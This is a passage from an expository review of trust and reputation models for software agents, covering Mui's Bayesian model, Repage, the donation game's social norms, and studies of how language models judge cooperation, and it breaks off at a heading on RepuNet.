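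Mui and colleagues also treat A's estimates as unreliable if the reciprocity between A and B is below the confidence level, 1 − δ, which is 0.95 here. This test seems to be a mistake, because reciprocity depends on how the two agents behave rather than on how much evidence A has. A supplier that shipped 80% of ten thousand paid orders would fail the test, although A could estimate its shipping rate almost perfectly.

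### Weighting chains of reports

A has no encounters with D, so it has to ask other agents. Suppose C and another agent, E, have both dealt with D. Mui and colleagues give each link between two agents a weight equal to the number of encounters between them divided by the required number, up to a maximum of 1. If the required number is 185, 37 encounters give a weight of 0.2 and 74 give 0.4.

The weight of a chain is the product of its link weights. Mui and colleagues chose multiplication over addition because one very unreliable link should make the whole chain unreliable. Suppose A has had 37 encounters with C and 74 with E, and C and E have each had at least 185 with D. The chain through C then has a weight of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the chain through E has a weight of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If E had met D only 37 times, the chain through E would have a weight of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

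A then rescales the chain weights so that they add up to 1. Weights of 0.2 and 0.4 become 1/3 and 2/3. If the chain through C gives D a score of 0.9 and the chain through E gives it 0.6, A's figure for D is

(1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.6) = 0.7

Rescaling hides how weak the evidence is, since weights of 0.002 and 0.004 would also give 0.7. If A has met C once, C has met D once and nobody else knows D, the chain's weight is 1/34,225, but rescaling raises it to 1 and A adopts the chain's figure unchanged. A can avoid this with the repair for Bergstra and Burgess's multiplication rule, which is to skip the rescaling and give the unused weight to its starting estimate. With weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the remaining 0.4 goes to the starting estimate of 0.5, and A's figure for D becomes 0.62.

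The 2002 paper doesn't specify how A gets a figure from a single chain. In the 2001 memo, Mui and colleagues had suggested a rule for this, based on how often A approves of C's opinions. A expects to approve of D if it agrees with C and C approves of D, or if it disagrees with C and C disapproves of D. If A agrees with C 80% of the time and C gives D 0.9, A's estimate is

(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74

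This rule handles bad witnesses better than plain multiplication. If A agrees with C only half the time, the result is 0.5 whatever C reports. If A never agrees with C, C's 0.9 becomes 0.1. A score of 0.9 that passes through four witnesses, with 80% agreement at each step, falls to 0.55, whereas Bergstra and Burgess's rule reduces it to 0.37. But the rule assumes that every opinion is either approval or disapproval, so disagreeing with a disapproval amounts to approving.

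Chains also overlap in real networks. The number of parameters in a full Bayesian treatment would grow exponentially with the number of agents, so Mui takes a shortcut in his dissertation. He deletes links with too few encounters and then copies each shared witness for every path that runs through it. The copies can distort the result because they add no new experience of the agent being judged, although Mui writes that using every path effectively increases the sample behind an estimate. Suppose agent F's score of 0.9 for D reaches A through both C and E, another witness gives D 0.3, and all three chains have equal weight. A's average is 0.7, but it would be 0.6 if F counted once.

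### Where the model falls short

Mui and colleagues promised to make the difference between trust and reputation explicit. In their formulas, B's reputation is the unknown rate θ, and A's trust is the expected value of θ given what A has seen. This separates a quantity from an estimate of it, but doesn't separate A's own experience from what others tell it. A can estimate B's "reputation" from its own ten deals without consulting anybody. The word takes on its social meaning only when A combines reports from several chains, and there it no longer refers to θ.

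Mui and colleagues do not even use the labels consistently. In the 2001 memo, they derive the same expected value with the same formula and call it reputation. In his dissertation, Mui calls it reputation in one chapter and trust in another.

Another weakness is that the model assumes encounters are independent, which Mui and colleagues admit is unrealistic for agents that deal with each other repeatedly. Because the beta estimate ignores the order of events, a supplier could build a good record on small orders and then cheat on a large one. Dependence also undermines the sample-size bound. If B's machine works or fails for ten orders at a time, 185 encounters contain only about 18 independent observations, and A's margin of error grows from 0.1 to roughly 0.3.

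The weights also depend only on the number of encounters, whatever happened in them. If C has lied to A 185 times, its link still has a weight of 1. Buying parts from C 185 times would also give C's reports full weight, even if A had never checked any of them. The model therefore doesn't make Jøsang's distinction between trusting C to supply parts and trusting C to recommend a supplier. This is surprising because Mui and colleagues criticize other studies for ignoring deception. Two later models, FIRE and TRAVOS, adjust for inaccurate witnesses. Folkerts's *A comparison of reputation-based trust systems* (2005) includes resistance to deception among its measures for comparing this model with an earlier one by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes. Folkerts had to build his own simulation framework because the field had no established way to compare such models.

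### Mui's typology and experiments

Mui sorts the kinds of reputation that researchers had studied into a tree. It first separates the reputation of groups from that of individuals, and then divides individual reputation by the evidence behind it:

| Kind of reputation | What A would use |
|---|---|
| Encounter-derived | Its own dealings with the target |
| Observed | The target's dealings with others, or the feedback they left |
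| Prior-derived | Its starting belief about any stranger |
| Group-derived | What it knows of the target's group |
| Propagated | Reports that pass from agent to agent |

The 2002 paper based trust on the evidence of encounter-derived reputation, so trust in that sense now falls under reputation. Mui calls encounter-derived and observed reputation direct, and the other three kinds indirect. He counts a buyer who reads other people's ratings on eBay as using observed reputation, which is odd because he defines direct reputation as what an agent has seen or experienced at first hand.

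Mui also tested whether reputation should depend on who is asking, using simulated restaurant reviews and 100,000 real film ratings by 943 users of the website MovieLens. The task was to rank other users by how much a given user would approve of their ratings, when that user had compared ratings with only some of them. The personalized methods, including the agreement rule from the 2001 memo, usually made smaller errors than a global method, but the global method did better in networks of more than 400 people when each person had compared ratings with only 25 others.

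The global method was a weak baseline, however. It found the most central user, with a calculation like Bergstra and Burgess's community trust, and gave everyone that user's ranking. It usually did worse than even a control that kept each person's own judgments and placed the remaining people at random. Commercial sites such as eBay combine many users' ratings, so a method that copies a single user represents them poorly. Film ratings also depend on taste, whereas two buyers are much more likely to agree about whether the bolts arrived on Thursday, so a personalized score would help them less.

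A second experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mui mixed 50 agents that always defected with 50 that played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. Agents met in random pairs, and those with higher payoffs had more offspring in the next generation. He ran 30 generations to find how many encounters per generation tit-for-tat needed to take over.

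Without reputation, tit-for-tat needed about 12,000 encounters per generation, or only about 2.4 for each possible pair, so agents often faced opponents they barely knew. Mui then let tit-for-tat agents refuse to cooperate at a first meeting if the opponent's reputation was below 0.5. Propagated reputation reduced the required number of encounters most, especially when agents could pass questions along up to three steps. Group-derived reputation had the next largest effect, followed by observed reputation, for which each agent watched ten others.

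Encounter-derived reputation came last and did worse than no reputation at all. Mui explains that an agent can't use it to identify a defector until the agent has cooperated with that defector once. This explains why it didn't improve results, but not why it made them worse.

The ranking probably overstates how well two of the methods would work in practice. Propagated reputation benefited from witnesses who reported honestly. Mui also grouped agents by strategy, so a few bad encounters with defectors could expose all of them, but a real buyer can't directly observe a supplier's strategy.

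Mui ends his dissertation by suggesting that whether information is about trust or reputation matters little, as long as it adds to what an agent knows about others. He proposes that his ranking of the methods could be read as a scale of how much social information each provides. The result for encounter-derived reputation doesn't fit that reading, because agents using it kept fuller records of their opponents than plain tit-for-tat agents did and still needed more encounters to win.

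## Repage: reputation as a belief about what others say

In their 2002 book *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci distinguish between image, which is what an agent believes about a target, and reputation, which is what the agent believes others say about that target. In *Repage*, Sabater, Paolucci and Conte (2006) describe a program they wrote to handle the two separately.

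### Two beliefs about one supplier

An image is a belief that a target is good or bad by some norm, standard or skill. Suppose buyer A has a good image of supplier B, which has kept eight promises out of ten, and four other agents tell A that people call B a bad supplier. A can accept that people say this, and so acknowledge B's bad reputation, while keeping its good image of B. The two beliefs don't conflict, because the belief about reputation is only about what people say.

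This isn't the same as the difference between own experience and reports. If C tells A "I think D is a good supplier", C is reporting its own image of D, and A can use the report to form an image of a supplier it has never dealt with. Much of what other models call reputation is therefore image in this theory. (The "image score" in the donation game is different again, because it is a public record of how a player has acted.)

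Sabater and colleagues describe two steps between image and reputation. In a "shared evaluation", A knows that C, E and F each think B is bad. In a "shared voice", A believes that C, E and F would each confirm that people call B bad. In a reputation, A no longer has specific agents in mind and believes only that most of the group would agree that people call B bad. A can hold either of the last two beliefs even if C, E and F all privately think B is excellent.

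Later statements of the theory define reputation less strictly. In *Reputation for Complex Societies*, Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017) define it to include a believed evaluation, the spread of that evaluation through a population, and a property of the target. In their example, a dentist's good reputation implies that he has some skill. This is hard to reconcile with the original theory, in which a reputation can be entirely undeserved.

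### What a gossip vouches for

Sabater and colleagues argue that an agent passing on a reputation claims only that the rumour exists, and takes less responsibility for the consequences. If A tells E "B is a bad supplier" and B then serves E perfectly, E can blame A for the bad advice. If A had instead said "people call B a bad supplier", E's good experience wouldn't prove A wrong.

They think this is why reputations spread further than images. An agent must form an image before it can report one, and it risks retaliation if the report turns out to be false. It can pass on a reputation without having dealt with the supplier, and can even add that it disagrees.

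The distinction also lets an agent listen to others and still judge for itself. It would learn too slowly if it ignored all reports, but if it believed every report, others would in effect choose its partners. If A stores a report as something people say, it can remember and repeat the report before deciding whether to believe it.

But nobody has to stand behind a rumour, so, as Sabater and colleagues point out, an agent that wants to deceive others about a target should present the lie as one. In their program, a report about a seller's reputation never raises or lowers the informant's own standing. C could therefore invent a bad reputation for B, to keep B's output for itself, and A would trust C's later reports as much as before. A could check that the rumour exists, which is all C vouched for, by asking other agents whether they had heard it, but Repage doesn't lower C's standing if they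 haven't.

### How Repage forms an evaluation

Repage describes a target by spreading a total weight of 1 across five levels, from "very bad" to "very good". A's image of B might be 0.2 bad, 0.3 good and 0.5 very good. A separate number, the strength, records how firmly A believes this. Sabater and colleagues chose the scale because people don't tell each other that Jane is "0.234 good". Repage also keeps an agent's rating as a seller separate from its rating as an informant, a distinction that Mui's model lacks.

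The program builds evaluations in stages:

1. A's memory receives contracts, their results, and messages from other agents.
2. Repage compares each contract with its result to produce an outcome. It also weighs each message by A's image of the informant.
3. It combines messages about other agents' images into shared evaluations, and messages about reputations into shared voices.
4. Outcomes and shared evaluations produce a candidate image, while shared voices produce a candidate reputation. Each becomes a full image or reputation once it is strong enough.
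5. Repage looks for serious contradictions and suggests ways to resolve them, such as asking another informant or placing a small test order.

The strength of an outcome is proportional to the price of the deal. A failure on a large order therefore counts for more than a success on a small one, which makes it harder for a supplier to build a good record on cheap orders and then cheat on an expensive one.

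When A receives a report, Repage leaves its content alone and reduces only its strength. Suppose A considers C 0.2 bad, 0.2 neutral and 0.6 good as an informant. Repage numbers the five levels from 0 to 4, takes the weighted sum and divides by 5:

(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.48

C's report keeps 48% of its strength. If C were a "very bad" informant, the report would have no strength, so A's opinion of D would stay the same. This avoids the flaw in Bergstra and Burgess's multiplication rule, which treats doubt about a witness as evidence against the target. However, even a perfect informant scores only 4/5, so Repage discounts every report by at least 20%.

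Repage combines evaluations by multiplying their weights at each level and rescaling the products to add up to 1. An evaluation with equal weights on all five levels has no effect on the result, so Repage first moves weak evaluations towards equal weights to reduce their influence. Suppose two reports each rate B 0.8 good and 0.2 bad, and both are strong enough to count almost in full. The products are 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 good and 0.06 bad.

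Multiplying separate pieces of evidence works for a yes-or-no question, such as whether B is honest, but not for estimating how often B delivers good bolts. Yet in *Reputation-based decisions for logic-based cognitive agents*, Pinyol, Sabater-Mir and colleagues (2012) interpret the weights as this kind of estimate, giving the probabilities of receiving goods of different quality.

Sabater and colleagues illustrate the program with a buyer that knows nothing about a seller, here A and D. C tells A that D is very good. A has no image of C as an informant, so Repage uses a low default for C, and A's candidate image of D is almost flat. Six other agents then rate C as an informant, three favourably and three unfavourably, so A learns little about C's reliability. A places a small order, and D delivers. A now has a good image of D, and because this agrees with C's report, Repage raises its rating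 of C as an informant. This strengthens C's original report, so A's image of D improves again. A threshold keeps this loop from continuing indefinitely.

Raising C's rating makes sense for judging C's future reports. But using the higher rating to improve D's image counts the same delivery twice, once directly and once through C. A Bayesian calculation that started with separate opinions of C and D wouldn't include that adjustment.

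### Acting on a rumour

Repage can store both B's good image and B's bad reputation, but A still has to decide whether to order. Pinyol and colleagues admit that Repage "does not tell anything about how to use" the evaluations it produces. They distinguish decisions about what to believe, how to treat a potential partner, and what to pass on to others. Repage was designed mainly for decisions about what to believe.

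Their answer is to place Repage inside a BDI agent, a program that reasons explicitly about its beliefs, desires and intentions. *Pragmatic-Strategic Reputation-Based Decisions in BDI Agents* (Pinyol and Sabater-Mir, 2009) gives an earlier version, which translates an image of B into beliefs about what will happen if A buys from B, and a reputation into beliefs about what people say will happen.

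Suppose A's desire for bolts on time is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its dislike of late bolts is 0.6. A's image of B gives a 0.75 probability that the bolts arrive on time and 0.25 that they come late. The agent multiplies each desire by its probability and subtracts the bad from the good:

(0.9 × 0.75) − (0.6 × 0.25) = 0.525

It does the same for other suppliers and chooses the one with the highest result.

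A reputation does not affect this calculation until A decides to believe it. If A has only heard people praise D, it knows what they say about D but has not yet formed a belief about D's bolts. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir's logic lets A add a rule that whatever everybody says is true with some probability, such as 0.7. If everybody says that D delivers on time, A can then expect D to do so with a probability of at least 0.7.

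A can't safely apply that rule to B. If everybody says that B will deliver late, the rule gives lateness a probability of at least 0.7, while A's image of B gives punctuality a probability of 0.75, and both can't be true. A must either use the rule only for suppliers it has no image of or choose which belief to revise. The 2012 version defines types of agent by how they combine image and reputation, but a designer still has to choose the type, much as Bergstra and Burgess's agents have to choose a policy.

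### Reputation as a group belief

*Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, by Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, defines reputation without numbers. It starts from Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of trust, in which A trusts B to ship bolts if A wants the bolts and believes that B is able to ship them, that shipping them will get A what it wants, and that B intends to ship them. The paper adds a standing kind of trust for an agent that has no order to place today but believes B would ship under the right conditions, such as payment.

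Reputation has the same parts, but a group holds the beliefs:

Rep(I, j, α, φ) = PotGoal(I, φ) ∧ GroupBelief_I CondCap(j, α) ∧ GroupBelief_I CondPower(j, α, φ) ∧ GroupBelief_I CondIntends(j, α)

The symbol ∧ means "and", I is the group of buyers, j is supplier B, α is shipping bolts and φ is having bolts on time. The formula means that the group may at some point want bolts on time, and that it believes B would, under suitable conditions, be able and willing to ship them and would achieve the goal by doing so. Herzig and colleagues require a goal because they think it odd to say that someone has a reputation for drinking coffee after lunch if nobody cares whether they do.

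In this sense, a group believes something when its members publicly accept it. Each member then believes that the group believes it, but need not believe it personally. Every buyer could therefore privately doubt B even though B has a good reputation among them. Herzig and colleagues reject the more familiar notion of common belief because it would require every buyer to believe in B personally.

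Herzig and colleagues present their formula as capturing Conte and Paolucci's idea, but it requires public acceptance, which is a stronger condition than talk. Suppose every buyer has heard that B cheats, and every buyer openly dismisses the story. B can then have a bad reputation in Conte and Paolucci's sense, because the talk exists, but the group doesn't accept the story. The formula also covers only good reputations. For B to have a bad one, the group would have to believe that B lacks the ability, power or willingness to deliver, which is different from having no view of B. Herzig and colleagues left for later work how an agent should use a reputation to decide whom to trust.

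### Simulations of gossip and markets

Conte and Paolucci ran their first simulations before Repage. In their Sim-Norm model, which Giardini and colleagues summarize, agents search for food on a 10-by-10 grid and can attack others that are eating. Norm followers never attack an agent that is eating its own food, whereas cheaters attack any weaker agent. Norm followers did worse because of their restraint, and letting them remember cheaters and retaliate against them didn't help. When norm followers also told their neighbours who the cheaters were, they did about as well as the cheaters in populations divided equally between the two.

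However, the listeners added the names they heard to their own lists of cheaters. Sim-Norm therefore shows the value of exchanging images, but it doesn't test reputation as the theory defines it.

In another version, some of the information was false. According to Squazzoni's review of *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, cheaters gained a lot when others mistook them for norm followers, while false accusations did norm followers little harm. Conte and Paolucci concluded that agents should pass on bad news even if it is uncertain, but good news only if it is certain. This rule may suit a group that wants to contain cheaters, but it is less attractive to an honest supplier because a rumour could drive away its customers.

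*Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* (Quattrociocchi and Conte, 2011) collects results from a simulated market of 100 sellers and 15 buyers who use Repage. Each seller offers goods of a fixed quality between 1 and 100. In each turn, a buyer makes one purchase, asks one question and answers every question it receives. A seller that runs out of stock leaves, and an unknown seller takes its place. Buyers therefore have to keep searching, but the limited stock also gives them a reason not to tell others about good sellers.

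Buyers exchanged only images in one condition and both images and reputations in the other. Average quality reached the same high level in both, but it rose faster when buyers also exchanged reputations. With only images, buyers discovered good sellers in waves, with slow periods in between.

A buyer without a complete evaluation of a seller answered "I don't know". Over 100 turns, these answers became common and stayed common when buyers used images alone, but began to decline after a while when buyers also used reputation. This suggests that reputation gives agents more to say, but not that what they say is true, since a buyer that repeats a false rumour also stops answering "I don't know".

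Quattrociocchi and Conte also report results for shares of lying informants from 0 to 100%. Lies did more damage when buyers exchanged reputations, but average quality was still higher than with images alone until about 60% of informants lied. Above that level, the advantage disappeared because the extra information was too often false.

Pinyol, Paolucci and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond Accuracy. Reputation for Partner selection with Lies and Retaliation*, likewise found that reputation helped buyers find scarce good sellers faster. They describe a trade-off between sharing images, which fear of retaliation discourages, and sharing reputations, which can be inaccurate because they involve no personal commitment.

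These comparisons support the claim that gossip is useful, but they don't show that agents need to store it separately, because buyers in the second condition also had an additional source of information. A fairer test of Repage would add a third group of buyers that received the same gossip but merged it with everything else they heard.

*Grounding Reputation Experiments. A Replication of a Simple Market with Image Exchange* (di Salvatore, Pinyol and colleagues, 2007) can't confirm an advantage for reputation either, because it re-implemented a market in which agents exchange images. The replication also wasn't fully independent, since Paolucci and Sabater-Mir co-wrote the paper.

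SOCRATE, a simulation of an industrial district that Giardini and colleagues describe, comes closer to a fair comparison because reputation replaces image rather than adding to it. Firms look for good suppliers and exchange evaluations with other firms at the same stage of production. In the image condition, the listener knows who made the evaluation and can retaliate if it is false. In the reputation condition, firms pass on evaluations without revealing the source. At the same rates of lying, product quality was higher with reputation, and the district earned higher profits when competition for good suppliers was harsh. But the conditions differ in whether firms name their sources, so the experiment tests the effect of anonymity rather than of keeping two kinds of belief separate.

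### Is the extra machinery worth it?

Sabater and colleagues concede that Repage requires heavy computation because the number of possibilities grows at every step of an agent's reasoning. If A's experience of D conflicts with C's report, A might place another order or investigate C, which means relying on still more informants. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2008), in *Cognitive Social Evaluations for Multi-Context BDI Agents*, add that cognitive reputation models need cognitive agents to reach their full potential, and that nobody had yet fully integrated the two. Sabater and colleagues defend the complexity by arguing that real social reasoning is just as complicated, and that simple rating systems are a poor substitute for it. Their argument is a good reason to use Repage to study people, but a designer who only wants A to buy good bolts needs evidence that the complexity improves A's choices.

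Pinyol and colleagues accept that numerical models like those in common use can be enough for simple applications. When Sabater and colleagues gave the example of A, C and D to ReGreT, an earlier model by Sabater and Carles Sierra that combines an agent's own experience with reports, the final numbers were very similar to Repage's. They defend Repage on the ground that it keeps the evidence behind its result, so A can trace why it thinks well of D. ReGreT does less well in the example of B's good image and bad reputation because it mixes reports of images with reports of reputations, so A can't later separate what other agents believe from what they merely repeat.

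Some evidence supports the richer vocabulary. Giardini and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Nardin and others that statistically compared Repage with other architectures and found that agents usually benefited from a more expressive language for exchanging evaluations. A numerical model could get part of this benefit by storing two numbers for each supplier, one for A's own expectation and one for what people say.

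Squazzoni's objection is more basic. He praises the 2002 book, but calls its simulations stark abstractions that refer to no particular empirical case, and argues that comparing one simulation with another can't validate the assumptions they share. He recommends experiments with people, or with people and artificial agents together. Giardini and colleagues reply that the effects of reputation emerge from many interactions, so a laboratory experiment can't easily compare information with and without a named source. But an experimenter could test the central claim about gossip without a whole society, by giving people a doubtful report about a stranger and seeing whether they are more willing to pass it on as something they heard than as their own opinion.

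## The donation game: reputation as a verdict under a social norm

Repage records what people say about a supplier, but it has no rule for which actions earn a supplier a bad reputation. Biologists and game theorists who study the donation game base their theory on such a rule. In each round, a donor decides whether to pay a cost c to give a recipient a benefit b, where b is greater than c. The donor cooperates if it pays and defects if it refuses. Other agents then judge the donor good or bad.

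Suppose c is 1 and b is 4. Two agents that help each other once each gain 3, while two that refuse gain nothing. But a donor always saves 1 by refusing, so an agent that considers only the current round never helps.

The recipient makes no promise and the donor doesn't depend on it, so the donor uses reputation differently from buyer A. A asked about supplier D to predict whether D would deliver, while a donor looks at a recipient's past to decide whether the recipient deserves help. A donor that chooses well earns a good reputation, which brings it help from other agents later.

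### Repayment by the partner or by others

A donor can recover its cost through direct reciprocity, where the agent it helped returns the favour, or through indirect reciprocity, where another agent does. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that agents using direct reciprocity consider how cooperative a partner has been towards them, while those using indirect reciprocity consider how the partner has treated third parties. Direct reciprocity therefore needs only an agent's own memory, which is also the evidence behind a trust system, while indirect reciprocity needs information from others.

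The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak gave a simple condition for each. For direct reciprocity, let w be the probability that the same two agents meet again after each round, and suppose that each can help the other in every round. Two players of tit-for-tat expect to meet 1/(1 − w) times and gain b − c each time. A defector that meets a tit-for-tat player gains b in the first round and nothing afterwards. Tit-for-tat does better if

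(b − c) / (1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b

With c = 1 and b = 4, w must exceed 0.25. At 0.25, a tit-for-tat player facing another expects to earn 3 per round for 4/3 rounds. That total of 4 equals what a defector gets in the first round.

For indirect reciprocity, let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. Cooperators help everyone except recipients they know to be defectors. In a population of cooperators, each gains b − c from one turn as donor and one as recipient. A lone defector pays nothing and receives help only from donors that don't know its reputation, so it gains (1 − q)b. Cooperators do better if

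b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b

The threshold is again 0.25, because direct and indirect reciprocity have the same underlying structure. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, found that their payoff matrices are exactly the same. In the formula, being recognized by a stranger plays the same role as meeting an old partner again.

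Both conditions apply to a population of cooperators facing a rare defector, so they don't explain how cooperation starts. If half the agents are defectors, cooperators waste more help on them, and the threshold for either w or q rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

The condition on w also assumes that agents recognize their partners and make no mistakes. One accidental refusal between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long series of retaliations. The condition on q assumes that reputations are accurate, that everyone who knows an agent's reputation agrees about it, and that a donor can refuse a defector without losing its good reputation. These are strong assumptions, and q may matter less than the formula suggests. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* studies a later model with graded reputations and private, noisy judgements. It reports that missing information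 mainly affected how the population settled and did not change the overall conclusion. Cooperation needed a higher ratio of benefit to cost if reputations responded weakly to behaviour, or if donors responded weakly to reputations.

### Four ways to judge a refusal

Suppose D is in bad standing and A refuses to help it. Is A now a defector too, or has it justly punished one? The answer depends on the social norm, and researchers have concentrated on four:

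| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

A's treatment of a good agent gets the same verdict under all four norms. If A refuses D, A becomes bad under image scoring and shunning but good under simple standing and stern judging.

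In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) write each norm as four digits in the order of the table, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. They print stern judging as (1,0,0,0), which is the code for shunning, but their description of the norm requires (1,0,0,1). In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) confirm that the last digit should be 1 by stating that refusing help to a bad individual leads to a good reputation.

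Image scoring is the simplest of the four, since an observer needs to know only what the donor did. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists found that it can't stabilize cooperation once agents make mistakes, such as failing to give help they meant to give. Under image scoring, A loses its good name by refusing D, which gives the next donor a reason to refuse A, so A would do better to help everybody. But if enough agents reason this way, nobody punishes defectors and defecting becomes the better strategy.

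Under simple standing, A's refusal to help D does not make A bad, but agents that keep helping defectors are also judged good. Under stern judging, those agents are judged bad. Under shunning, A becomes bad whether it helps D or refuses, so bad reputations spread to agents that did nothing except meet one with a bad reputation.

Pires and colleagues calculated how much cooperation each norm supports in a model of 100 agents. Agents could always help, never help or help only recipients with good reputations, and they tended to copy whichever strategy was earning more. The benefit to the recipient was five times the cost to the donor, and agents made mistakes in acting and judging 1% of the time. When all agents shared the same opinions, donors helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning.

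Simple standing and stern judging both belong to the "leading eight", the norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found can maintain cooperation despite errors. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* uses "social norm" for a pair of rules, one for judging donors and one for deciding whom to help. The table gives only the rule for judging.

A reputation in this game therefore differs from a success rate. Suppose A helped eight recipients in good standing and refused two in bad standing. If each refusal counts as a failure, A's beta estimate is 0.75, the same as supplier B's, but all ten decisions are good under stern judging.

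### When observers disagree

The high scores for stern judging assume public assessment, in which everybody shares one verdict on each agent. Under private assessment, agents form their own verdicts, and one mistake can spread.

Suppose agents follow stern judging, and everybody considers D good except C, which misremembers. A helps D. Most observers approve, but C believes A helped a bad agent and marks A as bad. When E later helps A, C marks E as bad too. If A had refused D, C would have approved and everyone else would have disapproved. Under stern judging, then, any disagreement about a recipient becomes a disagreement about the donor, whether the donor helps or refuses. Under simple standing, this happens only if the donor refuses, and under shunning, only if the donor helps. It never happens under image scoring, because the verdict doesn't depend on the recipient's reputation.

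The equations that Pires and colleagues use show how fast the damage can grow. Suppose all agents use stern judging and help only recipients they consider good. An observer then approves of a donor exactly when the two agree about the recipient. If each agent independently considers any other agent good with probability r, the probability that two of them agree is

r² + (1 − r)²

This becomes the new value of r. If r starts at 0.99 and nobody makes another mistake, it falls to 0.98 after one round of judging, then to 0.96, 0.93, 0.86, 0.76, 0.64, 0.54 and 0.50. By then, opinions are no better than coin tosses. An agent that never helps anyone also looks good to half the observers, since half of them consider any given recipient bad. Helping no longer improves an agent's reputation, so defectors save the cost of helping without hurting theirs.

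Gossip can stop this. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) describes a model by Mari Kawakatsu and colleagues in which agents play, judge privately, and then gossip before they play again. The model is equivalent to private assessment when there is no gossip and to public assessment when gossip is endless. Kawakatsu and colleagues calculated a critical duration of gossip between these extremes.

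Pires and colleagues use a similar model, in which an agent that gossips adopts another's opinion. After gossip of scaled duration t, a fraction e^(−t) of disagreements remains, which is 37% for a duration of 1 and 5% for a duration of 3. In the example with stern judging, each round of judging roughly doubles a small disagreement, so gossip has to remove more than half of it before the next round, which requires a t of about 0.69 or more.

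Adopting another agent's opinion produces agreement, but the opinion may be false. In the example, gossip would restore D's good name because most agents were right about D. If most had been wrong, C could have adopted their mistake. Liars are a greater danger. Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016), in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, added deceptive strategies to a population that relied on reputation. Agents stopped agreeing about who was good, and cooperation collapsed.

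### Learning to care about a good name

Even with public reputations and an effective norm, universal defection remains an equilibrium, because agents gain nothing from a good reputation when nobody helps anyone. A norm can therefore make cooperation stable without getting a population of defectors to start cooperating.

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents could learn to cooperate by trial and error. Ten agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action from the rewards it brings. A central observer assigned public reputations by stern judging. The agents played 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters in each of 20 runs with different random seeds.

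Models in which agents copy successful neighbours predict about 70% cooperation when the benefit is five times the cost. At that ratio, the Q-learners cooperated hardly more under stern judging than under an ineffective norm. When the benefit was ten times the cost, they reached only about 40% cooperation. Anastassacos and colleagues suggest that agents behave too erratically at first to learn that a good reputation is beneficial, and that defection looks better in the meantime.

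It helped to include some agents with fixed strategies that steered the rest towards cooperation, and to give each agent a bonus based on how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. Together, these changes stabilized cooperation even when agents also had to learn how to judge one another.

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) place a single learner in a population that already follows simple standing or stern judging. Their method traces how the learner's act changes its reputation, how that reputation changes other agents' behaviour, and how their behaviour changes the learner's reward. The learner reached 99% of the benchmark for full cooperation, while four other learning methods settled on treating every recipient alike. The method added no bonus, but the learner only had to fit into a population where reputation already worked.

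### Language models as judges

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about generosity and blame, so they may already apply a social norm before they play any game. Pires and colleagues tested for such a norm in 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 2. They wrote 43,200 short prompts in which one person helps another or refuses, varying the names, the wording and the kind of help. Each prompt included the recipient's earlier reputation, and the model had to judge whether the donor was now good or bad. The models had to rely on the prompt alone because they had no past interactions with anyone.

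Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients but differed over refusing them, which put these models between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger versions were usually closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

Pires and colleagues then used these verdicts in their mathematical model of a population, assuming that everyone consults the same language model and adopts its verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B produced the most cooperation when reputations were public but almost none when they were private, which is consistent with how disagreement spreads under stern judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose verdicts nearly followed image scoring, produced moderate cooperation in both cases.

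GPT-4o's verdicts were close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of refusing to help a good recipient, and this small departure from the norm was enough to keep cooperation low. Many models also changed their verdicts depending on the kind of help at stake and, to a lesser degree, the gender and cultural background that the names suggested.

Asking a model to promote cooperation doesn't necessarily improve its norm. When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximize cooperation, every model they tested moved towards image scoring. That is a sensible choice if reputations are private, but simple standing and stern judging both do better if reputations are public, so the instruction could then lead a model to a worse norm.

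These results concern how models judge others, and a model may behave differently when cooperating reduces its own payoff. *SODE* (2026), a framework for testing the social behaviour of language-model agents, pairs an agent with a stranger for a single round and shows it the stranger's public score and a short history. To measure how the agent responds to others' reputations, the test compares how often it cooperates with strangers whose scores are high, medium and low. A separate test measures how much the agent's own reputation influences its choices by varying whether others can observe them. In both tests, the agent has never met the stranger and will not meet it again, which rules out direct reciprocity.

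### RepuNet: encounters and gossip together

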